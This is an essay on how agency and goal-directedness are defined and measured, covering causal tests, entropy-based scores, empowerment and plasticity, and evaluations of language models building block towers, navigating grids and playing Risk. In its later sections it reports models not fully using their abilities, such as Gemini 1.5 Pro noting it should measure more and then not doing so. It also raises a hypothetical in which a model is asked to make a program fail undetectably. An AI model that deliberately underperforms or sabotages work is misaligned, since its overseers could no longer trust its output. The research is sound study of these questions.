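*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A firm is an agent because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

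In their corridor, ice covers the floor. The mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse can't see it before stepping. If it steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it steps left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so treacherous that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't choose. Either change alone swaps the two numbers, so a mouse that wants cheese should now step left.

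The test goes like this:

1. Put the mouse in the corridor many times, until its behaviour settles, and record its policy.
2. Change the ice or the usual place of the cheese, and keep the change for many more trials so that the mouse can learn about it. See whether the policy changes.
3. Arrange things so that the mouse's steps no longer affect where it lands. If it was choosing its steps for their effects, its policy should no longer depend on where the cheese usually is.
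4. Let the steps work again, but hand out the cheese regardless of where the mouse lands. If the mouse now stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

An algorithm uses such results to identify the step as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose a best policy and never switch between equally good ones for no reason.

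Influence comes in at the third step, because a policy that kept following the cheese after the mouse's movements had lost their effects would be responding for some other reason. But the movements needn't make a difference in the mouse's present surroundings, as long as its policy would change in some arrangement where they did.

### A reflex fixed by evolution

A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat trained programs the same way. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually can't adapt and so isn't an agent by itself.

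The same reasoning applies to evolution. Suppose a mouse inherits a fixed reflex to step towards the smell of cheese and cannot learn. On treacherous ice it keeps stepping towards the smell and usually goes hungry, so it is not an agent. Over many generations, however, mice that step away from the smell would leave more offspring and the reflex would reverse, so the mouse together with its evolutionary history does adapt.

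This is an odd result if we want to know what the mouse does, because the individual mouse takes the steps but its lineage does the adapting. Including evolution also makes the definition far too broad. Mice would probably have evolved slower hearts if slower hearts had served them better, so we would have to count their heartbeats as decisions, along with digestion and shivering. But if we leave evolution out, no creature whose behavior consists entirely of fixed reflexes is an agent.

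A toad can meet this definition even though it can't correct its tongue in flight, because it adapts between strikes. When experimenters cut the tongue nerve of some toads, the toads changed their policy once their old way of opening their mouths stopped working.

The paramecium is harder to classify. Its learned reaction to a tone doesn't show that it adapts to the effects of its own actions, since the tone, not the cell's own actions, predicts the shock. The cell in the dead-end channel provides better evidence, because it retreated further after short retreats had kept failing. But it may have had a fixed rule all along of retreating further after many failures, in which case its policy never changed.

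### How well a goal predicts the mouse's steps

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it. They measure how much better we predict the system's behaviour if we assume it pursues a goal than if we assume it chooses at random. In their example, a simulated mouse in a corridor can tell which side the cheese is on. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and here it is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

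A goal predicts nothing definite until we know how good the mouse is at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it. With a single step to predict, these policies have the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how strongly the goal governs the choice. At β = 0 the mouse tosses a coin, and as β grows it steps towards the cheese more and more reliably. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best:

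MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ log π′(D | S) − log(1/n) ]

Here π is the mouse's real policy, π′ is one of the predicting policies, D is the step, S is what the mouse observes, n is the number of options, and E is the average over what the mouse really does. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

Take a mouse that steps towards the cheese nine times in ten:

1. The best prediction also gives a probability of 0.9. This requires e^2β = 9, so β = log 3, or about 1.10.
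2. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's steps is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.325.
3. A coin toss gives log 0.5, or about −0.693.
4. The difference is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

A mouse that succeeds eight times in ten scores 0.19, one that never fails scores 0.69, and one that steps at random scores zero. We can read the score as evidence that the mouse isn't stepping at random. If a mouse steps towards the cheese in nine of ten trials, a policy of doing so with probability 0.9, which scores 0.37, makes that exact run about 40 times as probable as coin-tossing does. A mouse that steps away from the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.37, because its failures are just as unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such mice negative scores instead.

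The score depends only on how the mouse behaves in the given surroundings, so a mouse with an inherited reflex scores the same as one that learned the same behaviour. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, only the mouse that can learn is an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier paper, also criticise its test because the modeller must label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". The algorithm finds an agent in the corridor only when these labels are included, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. MEG needs no labels, but it has a corresponding weakness. A goal may fit a system's behaviour only in the surroundings where we observed it, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they lead into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring how behaviour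 changes after interventions, as the earlier test does, might help to separate true goals from spurious ones.

### What happens when the steps have no effect

Now suppose that an experimenter gives the mouse cheese on half the trials, whatever it does. The mouse still steps towards the smell nine times in ten. All policies now have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is to toss a coin. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese therefore gives the same prediction as assuming that it steps at random, and the score is log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, a system's goal-directedness is zero with respect to any utility that its decisions cannot causally affect.

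The proof is sound, but a positive score shows only that the mouse has some influence over getting the cheese, not how much. If the nine-in-ten mouse is back on ice, where it slips a quarter of the time, a step towards the cheese has an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 1, and a step away has −0.5 instead of −1. Doubling β makes the prediction fit as well as before, so the score remains 0.37. It is still 0.37 if the mouse lands where it intended only 51 times in 100, but at exactly 50 it drops to zero. This follows from another of the paper's results, that multiplying a utility function by a non-zero constant leaves the score unchanged.

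Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the definition is too permissive. If there is no cheese in the maze, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random can't be distinguished from one that is looking for cheese. They conclude that, unless the definition is qualified, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This is a fair criticism of the informal definition, on which behaviour is goal-directed if it fits the hypothesis that the system is optimising something, but not of the formula, which gives every mouse in the empty maze a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it only means that behaviour in an empty maze is not evidence for or against goal-directedness.

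They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it steps, and suggest that the verdict now depends on how we model the case. It does, but only through our choice of outcome. If the outcome is just whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the formula again gives zero. If the outcome also includes which side the mouse falls in from, its steps make a difference and the score can be positive.

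MacDermott and colleagues accept that this choice matters a great deal. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so the actions must not count as the outcome. The difficulty of the task matters too, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a system was trying to reach it. In a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, the best policy scored 37.8 when the target was a single square, 16.8 when it was three squares and 18.9 when it was four.

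Not every measure of goal-directedness requires influence. One measure in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is how often a program moving through a grid picks one of the best available moves. If the moves had no effect, they would all be equally good, and a program that chose moves at random would get a perfect score.

### Empowerment and plasticity

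For the *amount* of influence we need a different quantity. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes:

empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; O)

I(A; O) is the mutual information between actions and later observations, which is how much we learn about one from the other. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions. On a dry floor, the mouse's step settles which end of the corridor it sees next, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it slips a quarter of the time, the empowerment is

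1 + 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

and if it slips half the time, the empowerment is zero. When actions have certain results, as Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of outcomes within reach. For instance, three steps along a longer dry corridor can end in four different places, which gives 2 bits.

Empowerment doesn't involve a goal. Because it is a maximum over the ways the mouse could act, it also doesn't depend on what the mouse does, and a mouse that always steps right has as much of it as any other. We can instead calculate the information that flows from a particular mouse's actions to its later observations. But this flow is zero for a mouse that always steps towards the cheese, even though that mouse has the highest possible goal-directedness. Once we know where it saw the cheese, we already know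 its step, so learning the step adds no information about what it will see next.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, add a quantity for the opposite direction. Plasticity is how much a system's observations influence its actions. They measure both directions with directed information, which takes account of the order of events. In its basic form it is

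I(O → A) = sum over i of I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much better we can predict the next action from the observations so far and the earlier actions than from the earlier actions alone. A system that always does the same thing or runs through a fixed sequence has no plasticity.

Abel and colleagues extend the measure to any two stretches of time, which makes it useful for analysing the toad's strike. What the toad sees before launch influences where its tongue goes, so there is plasticity from the period before launch to the tongue's flight. There is no plasticity within the flight, because nothing that happens to the waxworm then affects the tongue's path. The measure distinguishes feedforward from feedback control without referring to aims or mechanisms.

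They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment, so the influence of Bob's moves on Alice (his empowerment) is the same quantity as Alice's responsiveness to them (her plasticity). They also prove that, over the same stretch of time, an agent's plasticity and empowerment together cannot exceed a limit set by the number of possible actions and observations.

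The example is a simulated mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the left end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't influence it. At the right end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. In the rooms between, the mouse has some influence over the light and can learn something from it. An agent can't maximize learning and influence at the same time, but it can alternate between them.

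In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) study systems that maximise plasticity alone. In a world with two states and two actions, their method found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger world, the simulated agent could enter a room where it could move freely or one where every action led to a random place. It went to the random room, where it had the most to react to but no influence over what happened. Csaky proves that a system with zero empowerment can still identify a hidden fact perfectly, while one with a great deal of empowerment may learn nothing about it. For example, a robot may control a light switch but be unable to tell whether a hidden latch is open.

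Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This makes influence in both directions necessary and sufficient for agency. For Burge's or Frankfurt's purposes, the condition is far too weak to be sufficient. The pupil of an eye responds to light and changes how much light comes in, so it would count as an agent, as would a thermostat.

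The necessary condition also has a problem. In a fully deterministic environment, what a system observes follows from its own earlier actions, so its observations add no information and its plasticity is zero. A mouse in a perfectly predictable corridor would therefore not be an agent, even if it watched carefully where it was going. Abel and colleagues recognise that this is puzzling, and suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's memory or beliefs instead. If a mouse remembers only its last few observations, even a predictable corridor can surprise it. That may well work, but the measure would then need more than inputs and outputs, and its attraction was that it needed only those.

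Plasticity also can't distinguish a reflex from learning, since both make actions depend on observations. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes reporting plasticity alongside a measure of how much the system changes, such as the size of its parameter updates. The mouse with the fixed reflex would then show plasticity without any updates, which is closer to the distinction Kenton and colleagues wanted.

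### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

All of these results depend on choices about what to include in the model. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence is unavoidable. They divide the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions and claim that each depends on a frame of reference, a set of commitments we must make before we can say whether a system is an agent.

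- **Boundary.** A person feeling their way with a stick can count as one system with the stick or as a separate one.
- **Source of action.** By the test of Kenton and colleagues, whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables we put in the model. If we leave out the cheese and keep only the mouse's position, the position looks like the goal.
- **Goal.** Behaviour never fixes a unique goal. A system that was indifferent between all outcomes might do anything, so indifference is consistent with whatever we observe. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing just that.
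- **Adaptivity.** A rule that links each situation to an action produces different actions in different situations, but the rule itself never changes. We can call it adaptive or fixed.

Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They are right about adaptivity, and the paramecium in its dead-end channel is a real example. We can describe its longer retreats as a new policy or as part of an old one, and whether the paramecium passes Kenton and colleagues' test depends on which description we choose.

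The argument about boundaries is less impressive. If we draw the boundary differently, we are asking about a different system, so naturally the answer may change. Abel and colleagues see this difficulty and reply that their case rests on all four conditions. The argument about goals proves less than it seems to, because it concerns what we can infer from watching. Once we intervene, we can rule out many of the competing goals. If we change the heater and the broken thermostat does exactly what it did before, we have good reason to deny that it was trying to affect the temperature.

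Dependence on a frame also doesn't make the choice of frame arbitrary, though Abel and colleagues say it is. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but once we choose a frame, the speed isn't up to us. For most purposes, the platform is a better frame than the moon. Likewise, a paramecium's membrane is a better boundary than a line through the middle of the cell, because the membrane lets one voltage coordinate the cilia.

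Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can answer some of these questions by experiment, by offering the mouse a different cheese or feeding it beforehand. If no experiment could distinguish two descriptions of its goal, it is not clear that anything is left to measure. They also raise a more practical difficulty with an example of two mice competing for the same cheese. The best step for each mouse depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

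*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a related objection to definitions like that of Kenton and colleagues. Such definitions model the agent from outside, so whether a system counts as an agent may depend on how much agency the observer assumes. The paper proposes defining how a system initiates actions from within. This is much the same problem as saying when control within an animal is control by the animal.

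### A movement that makes no difference

An organism's movement may be functional and still, by chance, make no difference to its success. The simplest example is a mouse with cheese at both ends of the corridor. The table compares it with the other mice, each of which, nine times in ten, steps towards the cheese it smells first. The floor is dry except in the last row.

| Mouse | Agent by the test of Kenton and colleagues? | Goal-directedness towards getting cheese | Empowerment over where it ends up |
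|---|---|---|---|
| Can learn, cheese at one end | Yes | 0.37 nats | 1 bit |
| Fixed reflex, cheese at one end | Not without its evolutionary history | 0.37 nats | 1 bit |
| Can learn, cheese at both ends | Yes, because it would adapt if one cheese disappeared | 0 | 1 bit |
| Can learn, but slips half the time | Yes, because it would adapt if its steps worked again | 0 | 0 |

The mouse with two cheeses scores zero because it gets cheese whichever way it goes, but it still walks and may still want cheese. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) distinguishes two ways a goal can stay hidden from an observer. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviours may leave traces that look the same. If we record only whether the mouse gets cheese, all its behaviours look the same, so we can't tell from the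 record what it was after.

A paramecium can be in the same position. If gentle stirring keeps the bacteria in a dish evenly spread, and the temperature and acidity are the same throughout, the cell eats equally well wherever it swims. Its membrane voltage still coordinates its swimming, and swimming normally serves its needs even if it makes no difference in this dish, so on Burge's description the cell presumably acts.

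The cell's goal-directedness towards food is zero. Its empowerment is also close to zero, at least over periods too short for it to reach a wall, because turning left or right hardly changes what it senses next. If agency required empowerment, the paramecium would stop being an agent in the middle of the dish and become one again near the edge. Babcock and McShea's theory implies the opposite, that a bacterium has *more* agency where no gradient directs it. Neither implication is plausible as a claim about whether the cell is doing anything, because it swims the same way in both places. Empowerment is better understood as a measure of how much a situation allows the cell to affect what it senses.

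These results contradict Burge only if we treat the measures as definitions of action. MacDermott and colleagues call goal-directedness a critical aspect of agency, not the whole of it, and *Active Inference* (2026) argues that goal-directedness and autonomy together don't give us everything we want from a concept of agency. MEG even fits Burge's view in one respect, because the utility function is a hypothesis that we use to predict the mouse, and the mouse need not represent it. A creature that represents no goal can therefore get the highest score if it behaves in the right way and its behaviour makes a difference.

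The conflict with Kenton and colleagues is more serious, because they do offer a definition of agents. If a paramecium's policy is fixed, the cell is not an agent by their definition, but Burge holds that it still acts. Both views can be right only if they concern different things, and there is good reason to think they do. Kenton and colleagues describe the central feature of agency "for our purposes", and their purpose is to find out which outcomes a system is trying to bring about. Their test shows whether a system behaves as it does *because of* the effects of its behavior. This is closer to Kelley's requirement that an aim explain the movement than to anything in Burge's account of primitive agency.

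No version of influence in these definitions determines whether a movement belongs to the whole animal or only to a part of it. The modeller has to decide that beforehand, in choosing what to count as the mouse's step. If we treat the width of a pupil as the decision and the amount of light on the retina as the outcome, the pupil will score as well as a mouse does. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm does group decisions into agents, but it groups them by their goals, so it wrongly merges a human and a robot into one agent when they work towards exactly the same goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error and hope to correct it. The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. When one part of a learning program chooses actions and another part evaluates them, a detailed model of the program contains two agents, while a coarser one contains only one.

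## A language model answering once and working in a loop

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can ask the model a question, take its answer and tell it nothing about what happened next. Or we can put the same model in a loop, where another program carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text the model is continuing.

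*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tests models in both settings, using a simulated world of toy blocks. In one task, the model receives the heights of a few blocks and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible. It writes one answer and the task ends. In another, it isn't given the heights. It has to measure the blocks, pick them up and stack them, and it gets a report of the result after each command. Saying that the model "writes" or "measures" doesn't settle whether it acts, just as saying that a gizzard "grinds" doesn't settle whether the gizzard acts.

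### Correcting the answer and correcting the towers

Even a single answer involves feedback, because each new token depends on everything already written, including the model's own words. In one run, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 centimetres. It calculated that two equal towers would each be 11.825 centimetres high, compared several arrangements with that height, rejected some as too high and went back to the best one it had found. If the text reflects how the model reached its answer, this is feedback control, because the difference between a draft arrangement and the target height affected what the model did next.

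But the model was correcting its draft, not the towers. If one of the heights had been wrong, the answer could have been wrong too, and the model would not have detected the error. With respect to the blocks, a single answer is feedforward control, like the marine toad's strike.

In the loop, the model can also correct the towers. Everitt and colleagues made some building tasks harder by replacing a command with a random one 20 per cent of the time. If the model ends up holding the wrong block, it can read this in the next report, put the block down and try again.

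| Sense of control | Single answer | Loop with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Over the text, and over the blocks only if a reader acts on it | Over the text and the blocks |
| Feedforward control | Over the answer's effect on the blocks | Over each command's effect, until the report arrives |
| Feedback control | Over the draft | Over the draft and the blocks |
| Standby control | Until the answer is finished | Until the task ends |
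| Guidance and reflexive control | Depends on whether the model has an aim of its own | The same |

The loop adds all this without changing the model, which needn't learn anything permanently from the reports. Sorbonne Université's course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* list what the surrounding program typically supplies: a memory, repeated calls to the model, a way to turn its outputs into actions, and often a list of goals included in every prompt. The model and this program therefore control the blocks together through feedback, much as a thermostat and boiler together control a room's temperature.

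### Learning what an output is good for

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned to produce its outputs. Supervised learning adjusts a system until its outputs match a set of examples, as when a program learns to label photographs. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely if it leads to reward. Both produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value of an output as a means to something later. Butlin concludes that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, he adds that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons.

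Language models usually get both kinds of training. They first learn to predict text, and developers then often use reinforcement learning to encourage answers that people rate highly. The Sorbonne Université slides report what Butlin says about four cases in a later paper:

- A chatbot without reinforcement learning is a borderline case. It depends on how systematically the model can learn from the text of a conversation.
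- A chatbot with reinforcement learning is an agent, although its training rewarded single responses and not whole conversations.
- The 25 characters of Smallville, a simulated town, are agents. At each step a program gives a language model the character's biography, goals and memories and asks what the character should do next. The stored memories, and the conclusions the model draws from them, let the character learn what works.
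- Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in the next one, is clearly an agent.

On this view, a model can act as an agent even when it answers only once, because each token is a step towards a response of the kind that earned reward. The loop strengthens the case for agency but isn't necessary. Oddly, the learning may have ended long before the model answers, so the finished model may fail the test of Kenton and colleagues. Butlin's criterion also seems to reverse Burge's judgement about simple organisms, since a chatbot passes it but a paramecium would fail if its reactions were completely fixed.

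Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions of agency instead of one test: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). An ordinary language model is somewhat goal-directed, because we can best predict what it does by treating accurate text prediction as its goal. It lacks autonomy because it does nothing until it gets a prompt, and it lacks efficacy because a person has to act on what it writes. Running the model in a loop with tools gives it some efficacy and lets it continue without new prompts, although somebody still has to start the loop.

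These dimensions describe well what the loop adds, but not all of them bear on whether anything acts. A taxi driver waiting at a station also does nothing until a passenger turns up, but the drive is still the driver's action. Efficacy measures how far a system's behaviour reaches, and Dung accepts that people who can move only their eyes have little of it but are still agents. On Dung's account, a system needs only minimal goal-directedness to be an agent at all, so a model that answers once already qualifies. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also recommends using several dimensions instead of looking for a canonical definition. That is a sensible way to compare systems, but it doesn't explain Frankfurt's contrast between doing and mere happening.

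### Reasons for scepticism

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) look for a position between inflated and deflated accounts of language models, and deny that the models are autonomous agents. Barandiaran's earlier definition of agency, developed with Di Paolo and Rohde, provides possible reasons for denying this. A language model doesn't produce or maintain the hardware it runs on, so it isn't an individual in the required sense. Its norms come from its training and instructions. It also isn't the source of its interactions if it runs only when somebody calls it. Putting the model in a loop helps with the last problem, but not with the other two.

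The second reason seems the strongest. The first is weaker because a patient kept alive by machines could still write a letter.

In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) challenge developers' common assumption that these systems can sustain coherent goals and adapt to new contexts. They argue that systems built around language models inherit the models' problems, such as making things up and being open to manipulation, and that adding memory and tools doesn't turn them into normal agents. These problems are a good reason not to trust such a system blindly, but a weaker reason to deny that it acts, because people also contradict themselves and fall for tricks. They are a stronger reason to doubt that the system has a lasting goal. If a small change in wording makes it pursue something else, we have little reason to think that it was committed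 to the first goal.

*Machine Intentions* describes an older objection, in which the sceptic holds that design fixes an artefact's purpose completely, so that what a Mars rover does merely extends the agency of the people who built it. This fits a puppet better than a language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose view the Sorbonne slides also cover, hold that something lacks a mind of its own if we can explain *each* thing it does by what somebody else believes and wants about that behaviour. A puppet fails this test because the puppeteer intends every movement, whereas a language model like Gemini passes because nobody at Google had any beliefs about which block it would measure next. Passing isn't enough for agency, though, because a falling leaf would also pass.

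### A thing without biological needs

The passages of Burge that Pollon examines are about organisms, so applying them to a language model is an inference. A language model has no need to survive or mate, so it has none of the biological functions that Burge requires. By Burge's standard, then, a language model is not a primitive agent, whether it answers once or works in a loop, and adding more feedback would not make it one.

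The obstacle is that the model's coordinated behaviour can't go well or badly for the model itself. If the tower falls, for example, that is bad for whoever wanted the tower, not for the model. The model doesn't lack coordination, because in the loop it combines measuring, lifting and stacking in one task. Its material isn't the obstacle either, since a cell that engineers built from scratch would presumably have needs like a paramecium's if it fed and divided.

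A language model might still act in some sense, because Burge also recognises agents that represent their goals. His account of primitive agency doesn't settle whether those agents must also have biological needs.

Someone could also replace biological function with a broader notion of function. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* argues that a movement belongs to an agent if the part that causes it has the function of contributing to the agent's overall function, and applies this to people, robots and teams. A model in a loop could qualify, since the model's function is to choose commands that help the whole system do its job. But a heating system seems to qualify just as easily, because the thermostat's function is to start the boiler when this helps heat the house.

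### How far models use their abilities

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

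In an invented example, stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average. The model could reach 18 if it used its abilities fully, and it actually reaches 17.1. It gains 2.1 of a possible 3 centimetres over random stacking, so its score is 0.7. A model with poor abilities can still get a perfect score of 1 by using them fully. Unlike the measure MacDermott and colleagues proposed, this one doesn't reward a model for being more capable.

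To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. For instance, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then used 10,000 simulations to work out how good a tower it would build if its estimates were equally accurate during the larger task. There were four such tasks:

1. Build the highest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them.
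2. Say how to divide blocks of known height into two nearly equal towers.
3. Work out such a division and build it, despite random commands and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.
4. Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and a reading was typically off by a tenth of the block's height. So one reading of a 9-centimetre block is off by about 0.9 centimetres, but the average of nine readings is off by only about 0.3. There was no penalty for measuring and no limit on the number of readings.

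Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Most didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both scored very high on the third task, though neither performed it perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the towers.

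In one run of the fourth task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Its towers were not the best possible. In a run of the first task, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the highest tower. It was able to repeat measurements in both runs, and nothing prevented it from doing so. In the run of the fourth task, it had standby control that it didn't exercise.

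Everitt and colleagues also tested whether models did worse only because the text had become long. Gemini models generally did better when led through the parts of a task one by one in the same conversation than when given the whole task at once, so length wasn't the full explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't close the gap.

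Developers may have trained the models to be brief and finish quickly. Such training would conflict with measuring a block ten times, so it could explain the gap without laziness. Everitt and colleagues point this out, and say they tested only goals that the prompt specified. A low score could therefore mean that a model has no strong goal or has a goal other than the one in the prompt.

### Useless keys and games of Risk

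A newer paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids of between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares, where it had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, so its success didn't depend on a few familiar layouts.

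The grids containing a key showed most clearly that the goal in the prompt was not the only thing directing the model's movement. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It may have learned from text about games and mazes that keys are worth having.

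The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, as well as plans several steps long, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this information. After the model had reasoned in writing, the probes recovered less about the map and more about the next move. Probes can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, but these results are at least some evidence that the model represents where it is supposed to go. If so, it is the reverse of Burge's paramecium, which has needs but does not represent a goal.

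*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) compared the plans that models wrote while playing Risk, a board game about conquering territories. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 per cent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 per cent. Gemini's share rose to 100 per cent once it held 20 or more territories. Across all models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. This doesn't show that keeping the objective in mind helped, because a winning player has more reason to write about victory and may also find it easier to conquer territory. A player can also pursue an objective without mentioning it.

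### Whose goal it is

Suppose a model works all day on a faulty program, testing each change and undoing the ones that fail, until the program runs. Luck can't explain this, because keeping to one result through many disturbances takes competence and feedback control. But if the prompt had asked for the program to fail in some hard-to-detect way, a model with the same abilities that didn't refuse could have worked just as persistently towards that. Success shows that the system can pursue the goal it has been given, and success on a longer task is stronger evidence of this, but neither shows whether the system has adopted the goal for any reason of its own.

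Kelley's reflexive control requires an aim that belongs to the individual. We could look for such an aim in the taxi driver by changing what the driver gets out of the trip while keeping the destination the same. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did something similar with seven language models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different animals or adopting different policies. Each model's choices were so consistent that a single ranking predicted, on average, 94 per cent of its further choices.

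The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing about these outcomes.

| What differed between the two texts | How often the first text won |
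|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a special effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer in the prompt, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, although the models could clearly write better when told to. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an essay about the experiments, reports that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve the writing. One reader objected that the models could probably tell that the competition was made up. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing. This only partly answers the objection, because developers may have trained models to react to harmful requests even when they look fictional.

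Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, report a result that seems to point the other way. They asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session, and correlated moderately (0.33 to 0.41) with the scores other models gave its work. But the tasks varied, so a model that reports low motivation to count to a billion may only be predicting that it will do the task badly. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same, so their experiment is a better test of whether a preferred outcome leads a model to do more.

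The models wrote worse for harmful causes without being told to, which is the best evidence in these experiments for an aim that the prompt didn't supply. The disposition presumably came from training, but that alone doesn't stop it from being their own, just as an animal's desires can be its own although they evolved. It could still be a narrow habit. Butlin uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees but finds nothing good about doing so. It is hard to call whatever produces his behaviour a desire. According to the Sorbonne slides, Butlin thinks that desires must also play a part in practical reasoning and develop in ways that make them fit together. The characters in Smallville fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals.

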